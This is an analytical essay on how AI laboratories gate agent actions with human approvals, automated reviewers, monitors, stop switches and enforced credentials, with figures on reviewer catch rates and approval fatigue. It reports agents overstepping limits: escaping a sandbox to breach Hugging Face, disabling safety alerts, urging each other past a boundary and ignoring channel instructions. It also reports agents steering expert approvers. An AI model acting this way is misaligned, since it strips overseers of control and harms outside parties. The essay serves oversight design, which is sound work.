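The earlier estimate that Claude sessions are idle about 80% of the time comes from *How Employment is Changing at Anthropic*, the company's October 2026 study of its own workforce. According to Financial Express' *From AI agents to IPO ambitions*, the estimate covers only interactive sessions and includes time spent waiting for new instructions and feedback as well as permission, so approvals account for only part of the idle time. If they accounted for a quarter of it, eliminating them all would shorten a 100-minute session to 80 minutes.

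Leaving a session idle may also lose very little. If the agent has released its processors, *D* is mainly the value of getting the result sooner, and the person it is waiting for is probably busy with another agent. NDTV's *Entry-Level Tech Hiring Is Slowing At Anthropic* quotes an engineer who described "an army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention." Financial Express reports an estimate that reading everything the sessions produce would take engineering and research employees 424 hours a week, apparently per employee, though a week has only 168 hours. The 80% figure is better evidence of a shortage of human attention than of wasted machine time, so laboratories should be more careful with *R* than with *D*.

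### Reviewers' hours

Suppose 200 agents send 120 approval requests a day in total. Three reviewers each have two hours a day for this work, and a request takes six minutes, so together they can answer 60 a day. The backlog grows by 60 a day and reaches 300 after five days. A new request then waits five working days for an answer, far longer than the four hours assumed for the filter.

Batching can clear the backlog if the requests are related. If five changes to the same library take 12 minutes to review together instead of 30 separately, reviewing the daily 120 requests takes 288 of the reviewers' 360 minutes. The remaining 72 minutes are enough for another 30 requests a day, which clears the backlog in ten days. Batches of unrelated requests save little time and encourage reviewers to approve the whole list.

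The other way is to raise the threshold for asking. If larger standing limits cut the flow to 50 requests a day, reviewers, who can handle 60, clear the backlog in 30 days. They should keep some spare capacity afterwards, because requests arrive in bursts. In the simplest queueing model, which treats the reviewers as one server with random arrivals and review times, the average time to an answer is 1/(capacity − requests). Here that is a tenth of a working day at 50 requests a day and half a working day at 58.

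A laboratory can also base the threshold for escalation on how many tasks its reviewers can take. *LEASH* (2026) uses a similar method for agents that operate a computer's screen and hand difficult tasks to a stronger agent. It first fixes the share of tasks to escalate, then sets the uncertainty threshold that would have escalated that share of a set of reference tasks. Some tasks are escalated at the start and others partway through, so the two groups together must equal the chosen share. If reviewers can take 6% of tasks and 2% go to them at the start, the later check should escalate 0.04/0.98, or about 4.1%, of the rest. The later threshold is based on each task's most uncertain step, because a single step above the threshold triggers a handover. A threshold based on the average step would send reviewers too many tasks.

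This method is risky because it matches requests to the reviewers a laboratory has, which may be fewer than it needs. If a request worth $2,400 in avoided losses falls below the cut-off, the laboratory should hire another reviewer or run fewer agents. Raising the threshold is legitimate only for discretionary requests. Where a tier requires approval, requests have to wait, so the agents can work only as fast as the reviewers respond.

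Safety monitoring has a similar shortage. Pistillo and colleagues report that Anthropic's automated monitors flag roughly 100,000 transcripts a week and that, after automated filtering, people review about 50 of them. If an incident produced 5,000 flags that needed human attention, reviewing them at that rate would take 100 weeks. Staff would presumably work faster in an emergency, but nobody has shown how much faster.

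### Moving between tiers

Reviewers should eventually spend less time on agents with good records. AWS allows standing approvals, in which a reviewer approves a pattern of action once and the agent can then take matching actions without asking. AWS says each approval should be tied to a specific command, type of input or resource, and be open to audit and withdrawal. The riskiest actions should be ineligible or need regular reconfirmation. Under these terms, a reviewer could approve "may rerun failed tests in this project for up to $500" but not the broader "may rerun jobs".

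The inequality also gives a rough idea of how long a record should be. After *n* reviews in a row without a caught error, we can be about 95% confident that reviewers would catch an error in fewer than 3/*n* of future cases. Review stops being worthwhile when that rate is below (*R* + *D*)/*L*, so the agent needs about

*n* = 3*L* / (*R* + *D*)

clean reviews. For the failed tests, that is 23. For the data filter it is 1,091, which would take more than ten years at two changes a week. Agents can therefore earn autonomy quickly on frequent, cheap actions and almost never on rare, expensive ones, even if they make no mistakes at all.

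The reviewer's catch rate no longer appears in this formula, so a reviewer who notices nothing gives every agent a perfect record. Before promoting an agent, the laboratory should plant some faults among the requests to check that the reviewer can find them. The formula also assumes that future cases resemble past ones, and it can't justify promotion for reserved decisions.

According to The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*, new users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, let it run without approving each action in about 20% of sessions, while experienced users did so in over 40%. But experienced users also interrupted it more often, in about 9% of work steps compared with 5% for new users. They seem to be replacing advance approval with supervision during the work. Anthropic also found that the longest stretches of unattended work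 (the 99.9th percentile) grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 between October 2025 and January 2026. These figures don't establish that the agent deserved the extra trust, because people may relax from habit, and those who distrusted the agent may have stopped using it.

After promotion, a person should keep reviewing a random sample of the agent's actions, chosen after the agent has acted so that it can't behave differently for the sampled cases. If reviewers sample a share *s* of actions and catch a share *c* of the errors in them, an average of 1/(*sc*) errors will occur before they catch one. With 10% sampling and a 60% catch rate, that is about 17 errors, compared with fewer than two under full review. A laboratory that can't tolerate 17 such errors should sample more or reverse the promotion.

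Demotion should be faster than promotion. If an agent breaks a limit, conceals something or causes serious damage, it should lose the permission immediately, along with every other agent running the same model, since they probably share the fault. The agent can start building a new record once somebody has found the cause. Ordinary mistakes need a gentler rule, because even a good agent makes some. Reviewing failed tests is worthwhile only if reviewers would catch an error in at least 13% of them, so an agent should be demoted only after several bad reruns in a row.

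The earlier rule that a new model starts with an untested agent's permissions matters here too, because models differ in how readily they ask. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju measured the accuracy at which each model passed half its cases to a person, which was 91% for GPT-5-nano and 53% for GPT-5-mini. Two Qwen3.5 models differed by 25 percentage points. A laboratory that replaced GPT-5-nano with GPT-5-mini would see far fewer requests and could easily mistake the drop for a sign of competence.

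The laboratory can shorten the reset by replaying old requests with the new model. It chooses several hundred archived cases whose outcomes it already knows, including some that the old model got wrong, and checks the new model's answers and when it stops to ask. A good result justifies a shorter period of full review, but some full review is still needed because the new model may behave differently when its actions have real effects.

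## What a human approval is worth

The shared data filter example used a guess that the reviewer catches 60% of errors. The case for asking a person depends heavily on that figure, because a reviewer who catches less than about 14% isn't worth the time and delay. In experiments published in 2026, some people approving agents' actions did no better than that, and experts adopted an agent's preferences without realising how much it had influenced them.

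### Formal and real authority

*Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) distinguishes formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, effective control over the decision. A research lead whose approval is required for every large experiment has formal authority over those experiments, but if she approves whatever her agents propose, the agents have real authority.

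In Aghion and Tirole's model, a principal (here, the lead) and an agent choose among projects that look alike until somebody studies them. At least one project would be disastrous, so choosing blindly is worse than doing nothing. The principal learns which project is which with probability *E*, and the agent with probability *e*. An informed principal picks her favourite project, which is worth *B* to her. If only the agent is informed, she ratifies the agent's proposal, which is worth *αB* to her. The number *α*, between 0 and 1, measures how closely their interests match. Before subtracting the cost of her own effort, she can expect

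*EB* + (1 − *E*)*eαB*

The agent's choice takes effect with probability (1 − *E*)*e*, where *E* is the probability that the lead studies the proposal and *e* is the probability that the agent is informed. If the lead has time to study a quarter of the proposals and the agent is informed 90% of the time, the agent effectively decides 67.5% of cases and the lead decides 25%.

Becoming informed is worth (1 − *αe*)*B* to the principal. With *α* at 0.9, that value falls from 55% of *B* when the agent is informed half the time to 19% when it is informed 90% of the time. A sensible principal therefore checks less as her agent becomes informed more often. Aghion and Tirole also find that overload and urgency increase a subordinate's real authority, and both are common in AI laboratories.

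In the model, it makes sense for the principal to ratify a proposal she hasn't studied only because the agent's favourite project is, by assumption, better for her than nothing. A misaligned AI agent may break that assumption. Suppose 19 proposals in 20 are worth 0.9*B* to her and the other is worth −20*B*. The average proposal is then worth about −0.15*B*, so an approver who can't tell them apart should refuse them all. Refusing every proposal the approver can't assess is a good rule for reserved decisions, though it would be absurd for $20 experiments.

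### An experiment on experts' judgement

*Who's Aligned to Whom?*, a study by Amaç Herdağdelen, Hailey Joren and Alex Tamkin of Anthropic, tested how far agents can steer the people who supervise them. It appeared on October 27, 2026, according to The Insider's *Аналитики в 86% случаев принимали решение, к которому их подталкивал ИИ-агент*. Mediafax's *Agenții AI pot influența judecata experților* reports that it involved 61 analysts experienced in causal inference, the use of data to work out what causes what. Fifty worked with Claude Code, and eleven chose to work without an agent.

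The analysts had to recommend whether a fictional farming cooperative should expand or end a programme that gave farmers advice. They made four choices in their analysis: how to measure productivity, how to compare farms, which farms the estimate should cover and how to weight the data. Each choice had two reasonable options. For example, an analyst could measure productivity as harvest per hectare or per unit of cost.

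For each choice, a coin toss determined which option the agent would favour. The researchers didn't tell the analysts about this. They instructed the agents to argue for their assigned options without misrepresenting the data, and to back down if the evidence supported the other option.

The analysts chose the agent's option 86% of the time, compared with the 50% expected if the agent had no influence. An option was therefore about 72 percentage points more popular when the agent favoured it than when the agent favoured the alternative. Obozrevatel's *ИИ незаметно манипулирует нашими решениями* gives the rate for each choice, from 81% for which farms to cover to 92% for which productivity measure to use.

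Analysts who had stated a preference before the agent made its case switched 60% of the time when the agent disagreed with them and 6% when it agreed. Afterwards, 77% of analysts reused the agent's arguments in at least one answer, while 15% said where the arguments came from. 52% thought the final recommendation reflected their own judgement more than the agent's. An approver's sincere belief that she made the decision herself is therefore weak evidence that she did.

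The agent had less influence on the final recommendation. When the agent favoured expansion, 54% of analysts recommended it, compared with 36% when the agent didn't. TecnoAndroid's *Studio Anthropic* reports that this effect was statistically significant in a simple comparison (*p* = 0.037) but not in the study's main model, which adjusted for differences between participants (*p* = 0.069). Both tests are one-sided, so they look for an effect in only one direction and reach significance more easily. By that stage the analysts had numerical results, and the task had set a threshold for a worthwhile gain in productivity. But the agent may already have affected those results through the choice of method.

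Following the agent in this experiment wasn't necessarily a mistake, because every option was defensible and the agent gave honest reasons. The researchers also made the agents' preferences unusually strong, and UA.News' *Analysts chose AI’s position in 86% of cases* notes that they tested only one task. The 86% figure therefore doesn't measure the share of bad proposals that experts would approve.

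Comparing the 50 analysts who used an agent with the eleven who worked alone also cannot show whether agents improve people's work, because those eleven had less experience on average and had chosen to work alone. Six of the eleven made serious methodological errors, compared with three of the 50, and they took a median of 90 minutes rather than 65.

The choice between defensible methods can change a conclusion. Nesta, a British innovation charity, had an agent repeat an analysis and found that the agent's modelling choices moved the main estimate by up to 100%. If an agent consistently preferred methods that made its own experiments look successful, a research lead could approve each choice for good reasons and still reach the wrong answer.

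Other research shows that people also follow bad advice. TecnoAndroid describes five experiments by Chiara Marcoccia, Walter Quattrociocchi and Valerio Capraro with 3,132 participants, who answered hard questions and could always say they didn't know. Deliberately wrong AI suggestions cut accuracy to about a third of what it was without AI, while people's confidence nearly doubled. Paying for right answers and penalising wrong ones reduced the effect only slightly.

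Experience isn't reliable protection either. The Transmitter recounts a study in which manipulated asking prices influenced estate agents' judgement as strongly as students'. The students admitted the influence, while the estate agents mostly denied it. Another study looked at 50 professionals who read mammograms, and the six most skilled missed more of the difficult cancers when they used automated detection.

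### Approval fatigue

The analysts at least considered the agent's arguments. People who approve requests all day may stop reading them, a habit known as approval fatigue. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, from March 2026, reports that users accepted 93% of the agent's permission prompts. By August the figure was 97%, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026).

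A high approval rate doesn't prove carelessness, because even a perfect reviewer would approve 97% of requests if 97% were fine. To find out whether people were reading the requests, Anthropic hired 1,053 testers for a coding study. It told them they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, the software replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command, which would not run even if the tester approved it.

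Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused the command. At that catch rate, reviewing the data filter would cost $550 and save $544. Testers caught about 17% of the commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

Auto mode, in which an automated reviewer checks each action in place of the user, blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands, or 89%. People refused only six of the 116 it missed. A laboratory that required both approvals would have missed 110 commands instead of 116, while still asking a person to answer every prompt. Human approval added little because people caught almost none of the commands, even though the two reviewers' misses were only weakly correlated (about 0.09).

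Anthropic published these results while announcing that auto mode would become the default, so it had a commercial interest in them. The testers were also working on other people's projects and had nothing to lose if the command deleted something. An engineer who spends an hour reviewing a change to her own team's filter should do much better than someone clicking through prompts. The experiment is strong evidence against relying on frequent, quick approvals, but weak evidence about slow ones.

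Users seem to treat larger decisions differently. They reject 39% of the plans Claude Code presents for whole tasks, compared with 3% of single actions, so they are evidently not approving plans by reflex. However, some of those rejections may be requests for small changes, and nobody has shown that users reject the right plans.

Anthropic found that 62% of users had at some point switched off permission checks or told the software not to ask again about shell commands, which can do almost anything on a computer. Understanding AI's *Keeping AI agents under control doesn't seem very hard* describes how its writer often didn't understand what Claude Code was asking to do, grew tired of approving its requests and gave it blanket permission for many common commands.

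Experienced users approve fewer individual steps but interrupt more often. Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code* adds that they interrupt more during complex tasks, which suggests that they save their attention for work that needs it. In the same February 2026 study, Anthropic concluded that effective oversight would require new ways to monitor agents after deployment and new ways for people and AI systems to manage risk together.

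### Automated reviewers as substitutes

Auto mode allows edits inside the project's own folder without review, along with actions from a fixed list that can't change anything, such as reading files. The reviewer checks everything else in two stages. A fast filter, set to block when in doubt, gives a yes or no. If it flags an action, a slower stage reasons through the case. On 10,000 real actions by Anthropic employees' agents, the fast filter alone blocked 8.5% of harmless actions. Adding the second stage reduced this to 0.4%, but raised the share of real harmful actions that got through from 6.6% to 17%.

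The published miss rates come from different tests and can't be combined into one figure:

| Reviewer | Test | Harmful actions missed |
|---|---|---|
| Paid human testers | 1,053 planted commands | 86% |
| Auto mode | The same commands | 11% |
| Auto mode, March version | 52 real cases of agents overstepping their instructions | 17% |
| Auto mode, March version | 1,000 synthetic attempts to leak data | 5.7% |
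| Auto mode, strengthened version | Synthetic attacks written by Apollo Research | 7% |

The real cases are the most relevant, but there are only 52, so the true miss rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%. Apollo's attacks were deliberately difficult, and auto mode missed 12% of them before Anthropic strengthened it.

Auto mode can prevent the kind of accident that worries research laboratories. Inside Anthropic, it flagged an agent's attempt to kill processes across about 2,000 units of a cluster and to delete the resources of training jobs running on hundreds of processors. If auto mode's reviewer blocks an agent three times in a row, or 20 times in a session, a person takes over the approvals.

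OpenAI offers a similar reviewer, called Auto-review, for Codex. Anthropic commissioned Trajectory Labs to test both products with 72 prompt-injection scenarios, each repeated ten times. Attacks succeeded 5.83% of the time against GPT-5.6 Sol with Auto-review, compared with 19.03% when the agent had full access. None succeeded against three Claude models with auto mode. OpenAI released a new version of Auto-review before the results came out. The figures measure the model and reviewer together, and Claude models without auto mode also resisted nearly all the attacks, so most of the difference between the companies may come from the models.

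Neither company presents its reviewer as sufficient. Pistillo and colleagues quote OpenAI's warning that such systems "should not be treated as a guarantee of security". Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* says the reviewer may allow some risky actions and still recommends that people themselves review high-stakes changes to production systems.

### How much people read

A second kind of automated reviewer reads transcripts after an agent has acted. At Anthropic, these monitors produce the 100,000 weekly flags mentioned earlier, of which people review about 50, or one in 2,000. Anthropic says the monitors flag one or two transcripts per thousand, which implies a weekly total of 50 to 100 million transcripts. People therefore read between one in a million and one in two million. Pistillo and colleagues take the figure of 50 from Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report and the flagging rate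 from its September post on the pace of AI development. The calculation assumes that both documents describe the same traffic, and it covers only the company's most-used internal platform.

OpenAI's reporting implies that between one in 10,000 and one in 100,000 transcripts from its internal coding agents were escalated for further review. These figures count escalations and date from March, so they are hard to compare with Anthropic's, though OpenAI's ratio may look better.

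Reading so few transcripts can be safe if the automated filter selects the right ones. Suppose 20 of the 100,000 flagged transcripts record serious sabotage. People reading 50 a week at random would find one about every two years, but they would find all 20 within a week if the filter put them among the 50. Whether reviewers see the sabotage therefore depends almost entirely on the filter. Anthropic says it hasn't extensively evaluated either the summaries that reach its reviewers or the reviewers themselves. OpenAI lists standards for the reliability of human reviewers as future work.

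### Planting flaws to test the approvers

Pistillo and colleagues propose that companies measure how reliable their reviewers are by planting flaws and counting how many get through. In one version, testers hide flaws, such as a code change containing a backdoor, among agents' ordinary activity and count how many are missed by both the monitors and the human reviewers. In the other, testers give senior staff flawed proposals for reserved decisions and count how many the staff reject.

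US regulators already require comparable tests in other fields. The Transportation Security Administration projects images of fictitious weapons onto airport screeners' live X-ray screens to measure how often the screeners notice them. Clinical laboratories must process samples whose correct results only the examiner knows, and face sanctions if they do badly. Pistillo and colleagues warn that such tests probably overstate everyday performance, because reviewers behave differently when they suspect a test.

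Pistillo and colleagues say nobody has publicly tested the people who review what company monitors flag. Anthropic's experiment with the 1,053 testers is the closest equivalent, but it tested people answering ordinary permission prompts, not the company's own safety staff.

A laboratory should also count how many sound proposals its reviewers refuse. A reviewer who rejects 80% of flawed proposals and 5% of sound ones can tell them apart fairly well, but one who rejects 80% of flawed proposals and 75% of sound ones is refusing most proposals regardless of quality.

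Measuring how often an approver rejects flawed proposals works better for routine approvals than for reserved decisions, which are too rare to give a precise estimate. If an approver rejects eight of ten flawed proposals, her true rejection rate could be from about 44% to 97%. If she rejects 80 of 100, the range narrows to between 71% and 87%. A laboratory that makes only a dozen reserved decisions a year could instead have approvers judge archived proposals, some of them altered, and pool the results over several years. However, this will feel less urgent than a real decision, and approvers may recognise the cases.

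Someone outside the team has to choose which flaws to plant and make sure that an approved one can't take effect. The flaws should resemble the mistakes that matter. An obviously destructive command would test whether the owner of the arithmetic grader was paying attention, but a change that makes the grader read only the first 300 words would test whether she understood the code.

### Making an approval worth more

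The testers' catch rate fell from 17% to 5%, which is the best evidence for asking people less often. But fewer approval requests aren't enough, because even fresh testers missed 83% of the dangerous commands. The remaining requests need to be ones a person can judge, such as a plan for a whole line of experiments.

An approver can write down what she would decide, and what evidence would change her mind, before she sees the agent's recommendation. The 86% study offers only modest support for this practice. A coin toss set the agents' preferences, so the agents would have opposed about half of the views that analysts had already stated. Those analysts would then have ended up on the agent's side about 77% of the time, compared with 86% across all choices. Stating a view early may not have caused the difference, because people who do so may already be more confident.

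The record would still be useful because it shows when an approver changes her mind. If she changes her decision 60% of the time when the agent disagrees with her and 6% of the time when it agrees, as the analysts did, the laboratory can see how much the agent influences her and ask another specialist to examine the decisions she changed.

Setting the standard in advance, as well as the opinion, may help more. The analysts' final recommendation moved much less than their choices of method, and only the recommendation had a threshold. For the duplicate filter, the research lead could decide before the run which arithmetic test to use, how large an improvement would justify adopting the filter, and which documents it must never remove. The agent would then have less room to argue for whichever measure favours its proposal.

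**An independent summary.** Anthropic removes the agent's messages and tool results before the automated reviewer in auto mode sees a case. This stops the agent from persuading the reviewer that an action is safe. When Anthropic left that material in, the reviewer did worse on the real cases of agents overstepping their instructions. No comparable experiment seems to have tested human approvers, but the analysts' habit of repeating the agent's arguments suggests that people have the same weakness.

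Removing the agent's account also removes useful information. If an agent asks to cancel a particular job, the reviewer in auto mode can't tell whether the agent looked the job up or guessed its name. A human approver can avoid much of this problem by first recording a provisional decision based only on facts that a script gathered, then reading the agent's case and a separate case against it.

A second AI system could write the case against the first one's proposal, but it may overlook the same things. In Nesta's repeated analysis, the human analysts had found that the data violated the method's core assumptions, but the agent did not find this in any of its runs. When a decision depends on such assumptions, the approver needs access to the data and enough time to check the assumptions herself.

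## Written rules and enforced limits

Even a careful approver offers no protection if the agent can act without asking her. A laboratory can deny an agent a decision by telling the agent not to make it, withholding the credentials needed to act on it, or using software to block the action automatically.

### One compute limit, three controls

Suppose a laboratory wants an agent to use at most 1,000 processor-hours a week, which cost $2,500 at the earlier illustrative price.

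| Control | How it sets the limit | What it assumes about the agent |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction | The agent's instructions state the limit | It counts its use correctly and puts the limit ahead of its task |
| Withheld credential | The agent's account opens only five processors, which supply at most 840 processor-hours a week | It can't get another account, or have an agent with wider access run its jobs |
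| Automatic stop | The scheduler adds up the agent's use and ends its jobs at 1,000 processor-hours | It can't hide any use from the scheduler or switch off the count |

The instruction is easy to write and change, but it works only if the agent complies. Withholding the credential doesn't depend on compliance, but it also blocks a harmless one-hour job on 50 processors, which would use a twentieth of the allowance. The automatic stop permits that job but acts late. If the scheduler updates its count every ten minutes and the agent's jobs occupy 600 processors, the agent can exceed the allowance by 100 processor-hours.

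Credentials and automatic stops work only if the agent can't get around them, which becomes less likely as models improve. An automatic stop also needs a working monitor. Ghaffary (2026), in *Agents turned off alerts, weakened system that flags AI misbehavior*, reports that OpenAI's agents disabled alerts and weakened an internal monitoring system during coding tasks. Engadget's *OpenAI's agents disabled their own safety monitoring systems* adds that in one case, on October 3, an agent cut off notifications to the security team and gave as its reason an employee's instruction not to send any messages about its task. The employee presumably only wanted to spare colleagues some Slack messages, so an instruction can also do damage when an agent applies it too broadly.

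### Agents that recognised the boundary

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing its models' hacking skills in an environment it had tried to isolate from the internet. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), agents got out, and from July 11 they ran code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers and obtained some private data. By July 19 they also had administrator access to one of OpenAI's own research clusters. OpenAI linked its agents to the breach on July 20, four days after Hugging Face disclosed it.

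During the July attack, one agent described it in its recorded reasoning as "arguably unauthorized" and potentially outside the intended scope, but the agents continued. Firmer wording therefore probably would not have stopped them, though the attack didn't test instructions alone, because the technical barriers also failed. A clearer test of instructions is the case of the speedrun model, which posted its result on GitHub after OpenAI had told it to use only Slack.

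One agent paused because it recognised that it shouldn't harm real infrastructure. Another agent then posted "GO" and set a six-minute deadline. Requiring agents to stop and ask for approval is useless if they accept it from each other, so approvals should come through a channel that only people can write to.

The tests also gave agents little reason to give up. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed in their unauthorised messages. A laboratory can reduce this pressure by accepting "I couldn't do this within the rules" as an answer, without penalty. This is easy to do, but it still depends on the agent being willing to give that answer.

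In late September, OpenAI later shelved the planned October public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, partly because of this kind of problem. Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that the model hadn't reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests. Engadget instead mentioned higher levels of deception than in earlier models, and OpenAI said more generally that it holds models back when it needs more time to meet its safety standards. None of these accounts includes a failure rate, so we can't tell how unreliable the model was.

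The decision makes sense even if OpenAI's internal barriers were strong. Once a company releases a model, customers set many of the model's permissions, and some grant very broad ones. In those cases, the main remaining limit may be the model's adherence to its instructions.

### The September response

On September 20, a model in an OpenAI training run contacted a public chatbot, although OpenAI intended the run to have no internet access. DonanımHaber's *Durum ciddi* gives times for the slow response mentioned earlier. The model got its first outside answer at 09:50, and the monitoring system raised a highest-priority alert at 10:02. A person acknowledged the alert at 10:05, but the run continued until 12:34.

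Detection took 12 minutes, and getting a person's attention took another three. The remaining 149 minutes, 91% of the total, passed after someone knew about the alert. Origo's *Aggasztó dolgot művelt az OpenAI mesterséges intelligenciája, inkább leállították* (2026) reports that the system did not stop the run automatically, although OpenAI had expected it to, and that it was unclear whether staff should stop it by hand. Srugim's *OpenAI עצרה אימונים לאחר שסוכן AI 'ברח' מהמעבדה* also reports that the automatic stop failed.

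A month earlier, OpenAI had explained in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that its teams are expected to pause an activity if they can't conclusively establish within 30 minutes that a highest-priority alert is false. Under this written rule, the run should have stopped at about 10:32, two hours before it did.

Staff had also received a warning before the July breach. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that a monitoring tool flagged suspicious activity on June 27, but on-call staff decided the evaluation didn't need to stop. Agents broke into Hugging Face's servers two weeks later.

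In both cases the monitoring worked, but the decision to stop came late or not at all. The best remedy is to reverse the default, so that a highest-priority alert pauses the run and a person decides whether to resume it. False alarms would add to the cost, but probably not prohibitively. Pausing the earlier $36 million frontier run for half an hour would waste $25,000, so one false alarm a day for 30 days would add $750,000, or about 2%.

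### What the 35 seconds covers

OpenAI described its stop mechanism, Control Room, on November 9. ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Develops AI Kill Switch For Rogue Models* (2026) explains how it works:

1. A research job registers with Control Room and receives an identifier, which links it to an approved safety case.
2. The job attaches the identifier to every request for output from a model.
3. Before answering, the software that runs the model asks Control Room whether the job still has permission.
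4. If a person or a monitor has stopped the job, Control Room refuses, and the model produces nothing more for it.

The stop therefore works even if the job's code is faulty or an agent has altered it. If Control Room fails, model output stops, which is the safer default.

The Indian Express' *OpenAI’s new kill switch can stop ‘rogue’ AI models in 35 seconds* quotes OpenAI as saying that 35 seconds is the maximum delay, counted from when Control Room receives the stop instruction. The delay occurs because the system temporarily stores permissions to handle the volume of requests.

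The figure leaves out the time needed to notice a problem and decide what to do, which accounted for almost all of the delay in September. The table applies a 35-second stop to that event.

| Who or what sends the stop instruction | Time sent | Minutes from first outside answer to stop |
|---|---|---|
| The monitor, with its alert | 10:02 | 13 |
| The first person to see the alert | 10:05 | 16 |
| Staff, at the 30-minute deadline | 10:32 | 43 |
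| Staff, when they actually stopped the run | 12:34 | About 164 |

A faster switch would have made little difference if staff had still hesitated until 12:34. CIOL's *OpenAI Builds 35-Second Kill Switch for Risky AI Research* notes that OpenAI hasn't published independent test results or disclosed how often it has used the switch and how many false alerts have led to interventions.

Earlier detection would have given people more time in July. Business Today reports that OpenAI replayed the incident with its new monitors, which raised an alert about 30 minutes after the agents escaped and over 30 hours before they breached Hugging Face. The result is encouraging, but OpenAI ran the replay itself, on an incident it had already studied closely. Mediafax's *OpenAI suspendă activitățile de antrenare ale celor mai avansate modele AI* reports that OpenAI looked for other cases like September's and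 found some that its monitors hadn't rated as severely as it expected.

Control Room cuts off only the model's output, so the job's ordinary code can keep running. If an agent has already started a script that deletes files, stopping the agent won't stop the script. A training job launched by the agent could also keep using processors, so enforcing the 1,000-hour limit requires a separate stop in the scheduler.

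### Approving an action and stopping it

Approval in advance and the power to stop an action protect against different losses. With *r* and *T* as the rate of loss and the response time from the earlier test for hard stops, and *L*₀ as the immediate loss, the total is

loss = *L*₀ + *rT*

A faster stop reduces only *T*. Approval can prevent the entire loss, but only if the approver sees the problem before the action starts.

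Deleting the only copy of the $300,000 checkpoint causes nearly all the loss immediately, so stopping the agent 35 seconds later saves nothing. A runaway job on 1,000 processors causes almost no immediate loss but wastes $2,500 an hour. Stopping it after 35 seconds limits the waste to about $24, compared with $6,250 after 2.5 hours. Prior approval wouldn't help if the job looked sound when it started and went wrong on the third day.

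The September event shows why a laboratory needs both written rules and enforced limits. Approval for a training run doesn't cover everything the model does during it, and the model contacted a chatbot without requesting approval. By the time of the alert, it had already sent information outside, and stopping the run could not retrieve it.

OpenAI argues that when models work for hours or weeks, checking single actions no longer shows where the whole sequence is heading. Someone therefore needs the power to stop the work even if every step was approved.

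### The case against tight permissions

Enforcement blocks useful work as well as harmful work. OpenAI says its stronger security requirements have caused "great cost and delays to frontier research". After the July incident, it paused many model runs that used tools, then examined workloads individually. A significant number were still on hold in mid-August. Singh reports for Reuters that OpenAI resumed reinforcement learning on its frontier models on October 1, 11 days after the September event.

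Tight permissions can also lead staff to grant broad exceptions. Suppose an agent needs twelve data sets and its credentials cover ten. Its researcher can apply for the other two and wait a day, or lend the agent her own account, which has access to 400. If she lends her account and forgets about it, the agent ends up with far more access than it would have had under a looser rule. Many Claude Code users made a similar choice when they switched off permission checks.

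Restrictions may also encourage agents to look for other routes. According to Origo, the model in the September run looked for one after its provided search tools failed to find what it needed. A laboratory should expect an agent with inadequate tools to test its limits more often, though this doesn't justify giving it internet access.

A list of forbidden actions will always have gaps, because nobody can anticipate every action. Singh reports that METR and Redwood Research found several new vulnerabilities in OpenAI's internal system in October, after the company had strengthened it. A list of permitted actions is safer because it blocks anything not on it, but that includes good ideas nobody had thought of.

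These are good reasons to enforce fewer limits and design them better, but they don't make instructions more reliable. A laboratory can often replace dangerous access with a safer substitute that lets the work continue. Engadget's *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training* describes an "offline world" of saved web pages, which agents can search without reaching live sites. OpenAI says training and most evaluation don't need the live internet.

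Exceptions should be quick to get, cover one job and expire when the job ends. In the data set example, software could grant access to the two missing sets for a week, so the researcher would have no reason to lend her account. OpenAI has reduced standing privileges, which is access that an account keeps even when its current work doesn't require it. If staff keep requesting the same exception, the laboratory should change the permission.

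### What to enforce in each tier

The strength of enforcement should depend on what happens if an agent ignores the rule.

| Approval tier | Can rest on instructions and records | Needs technical enforcement |
|---|---|---|
| Act alone | How the agent plans and carries out its work | The edge of the sandbox, the compute limit and access to sensitive data |
| Act and report | Which permitted action to take, and how to explain it | A log the agent can't edit, and an automatic pause if damage could spread before anyone reads the report |
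| One person approves first | What the approver should consider | A credential that works only after sign-off, for that action alone |
| An independent body approves first | How the body reaches its decision | A credential that someone outside the team issues after the body agrees, and no agent access to the approval system |

Within the first two tiers, a laboratory can govern most choices with written instructions, because breaking an instruction usually causes a small loss that people can find in the log and repair. If an agent is told to test its ideas on small models first and doesn't, it wastes some of its budget, but the budget itself needs a hard limit.

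The two tiers that require prior approval need technical enforcement for every action. If an agent is told to wait for approval but has permanent permission to merge changes to the grader, it is in practice in the "act alone" tier. The merge software itself should check for an approval, and the agent should be unable to create one.

Software cannot check compliance with some important rules. A laboratory may tell its agents not to prefer training methods that make models harder to monitor, but it cannot enforce this by limiting their credentials, since the same credentials let an agent choose a method for a good reason or a bad one. The laboratory can only record the choices and have people examine a sample of them.

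If a laboratory can't yet enforce a required sign-off, it should keep the credentials for that action away from agents and have a person carry it out. An agent can still prepare the command and the evidence for it.
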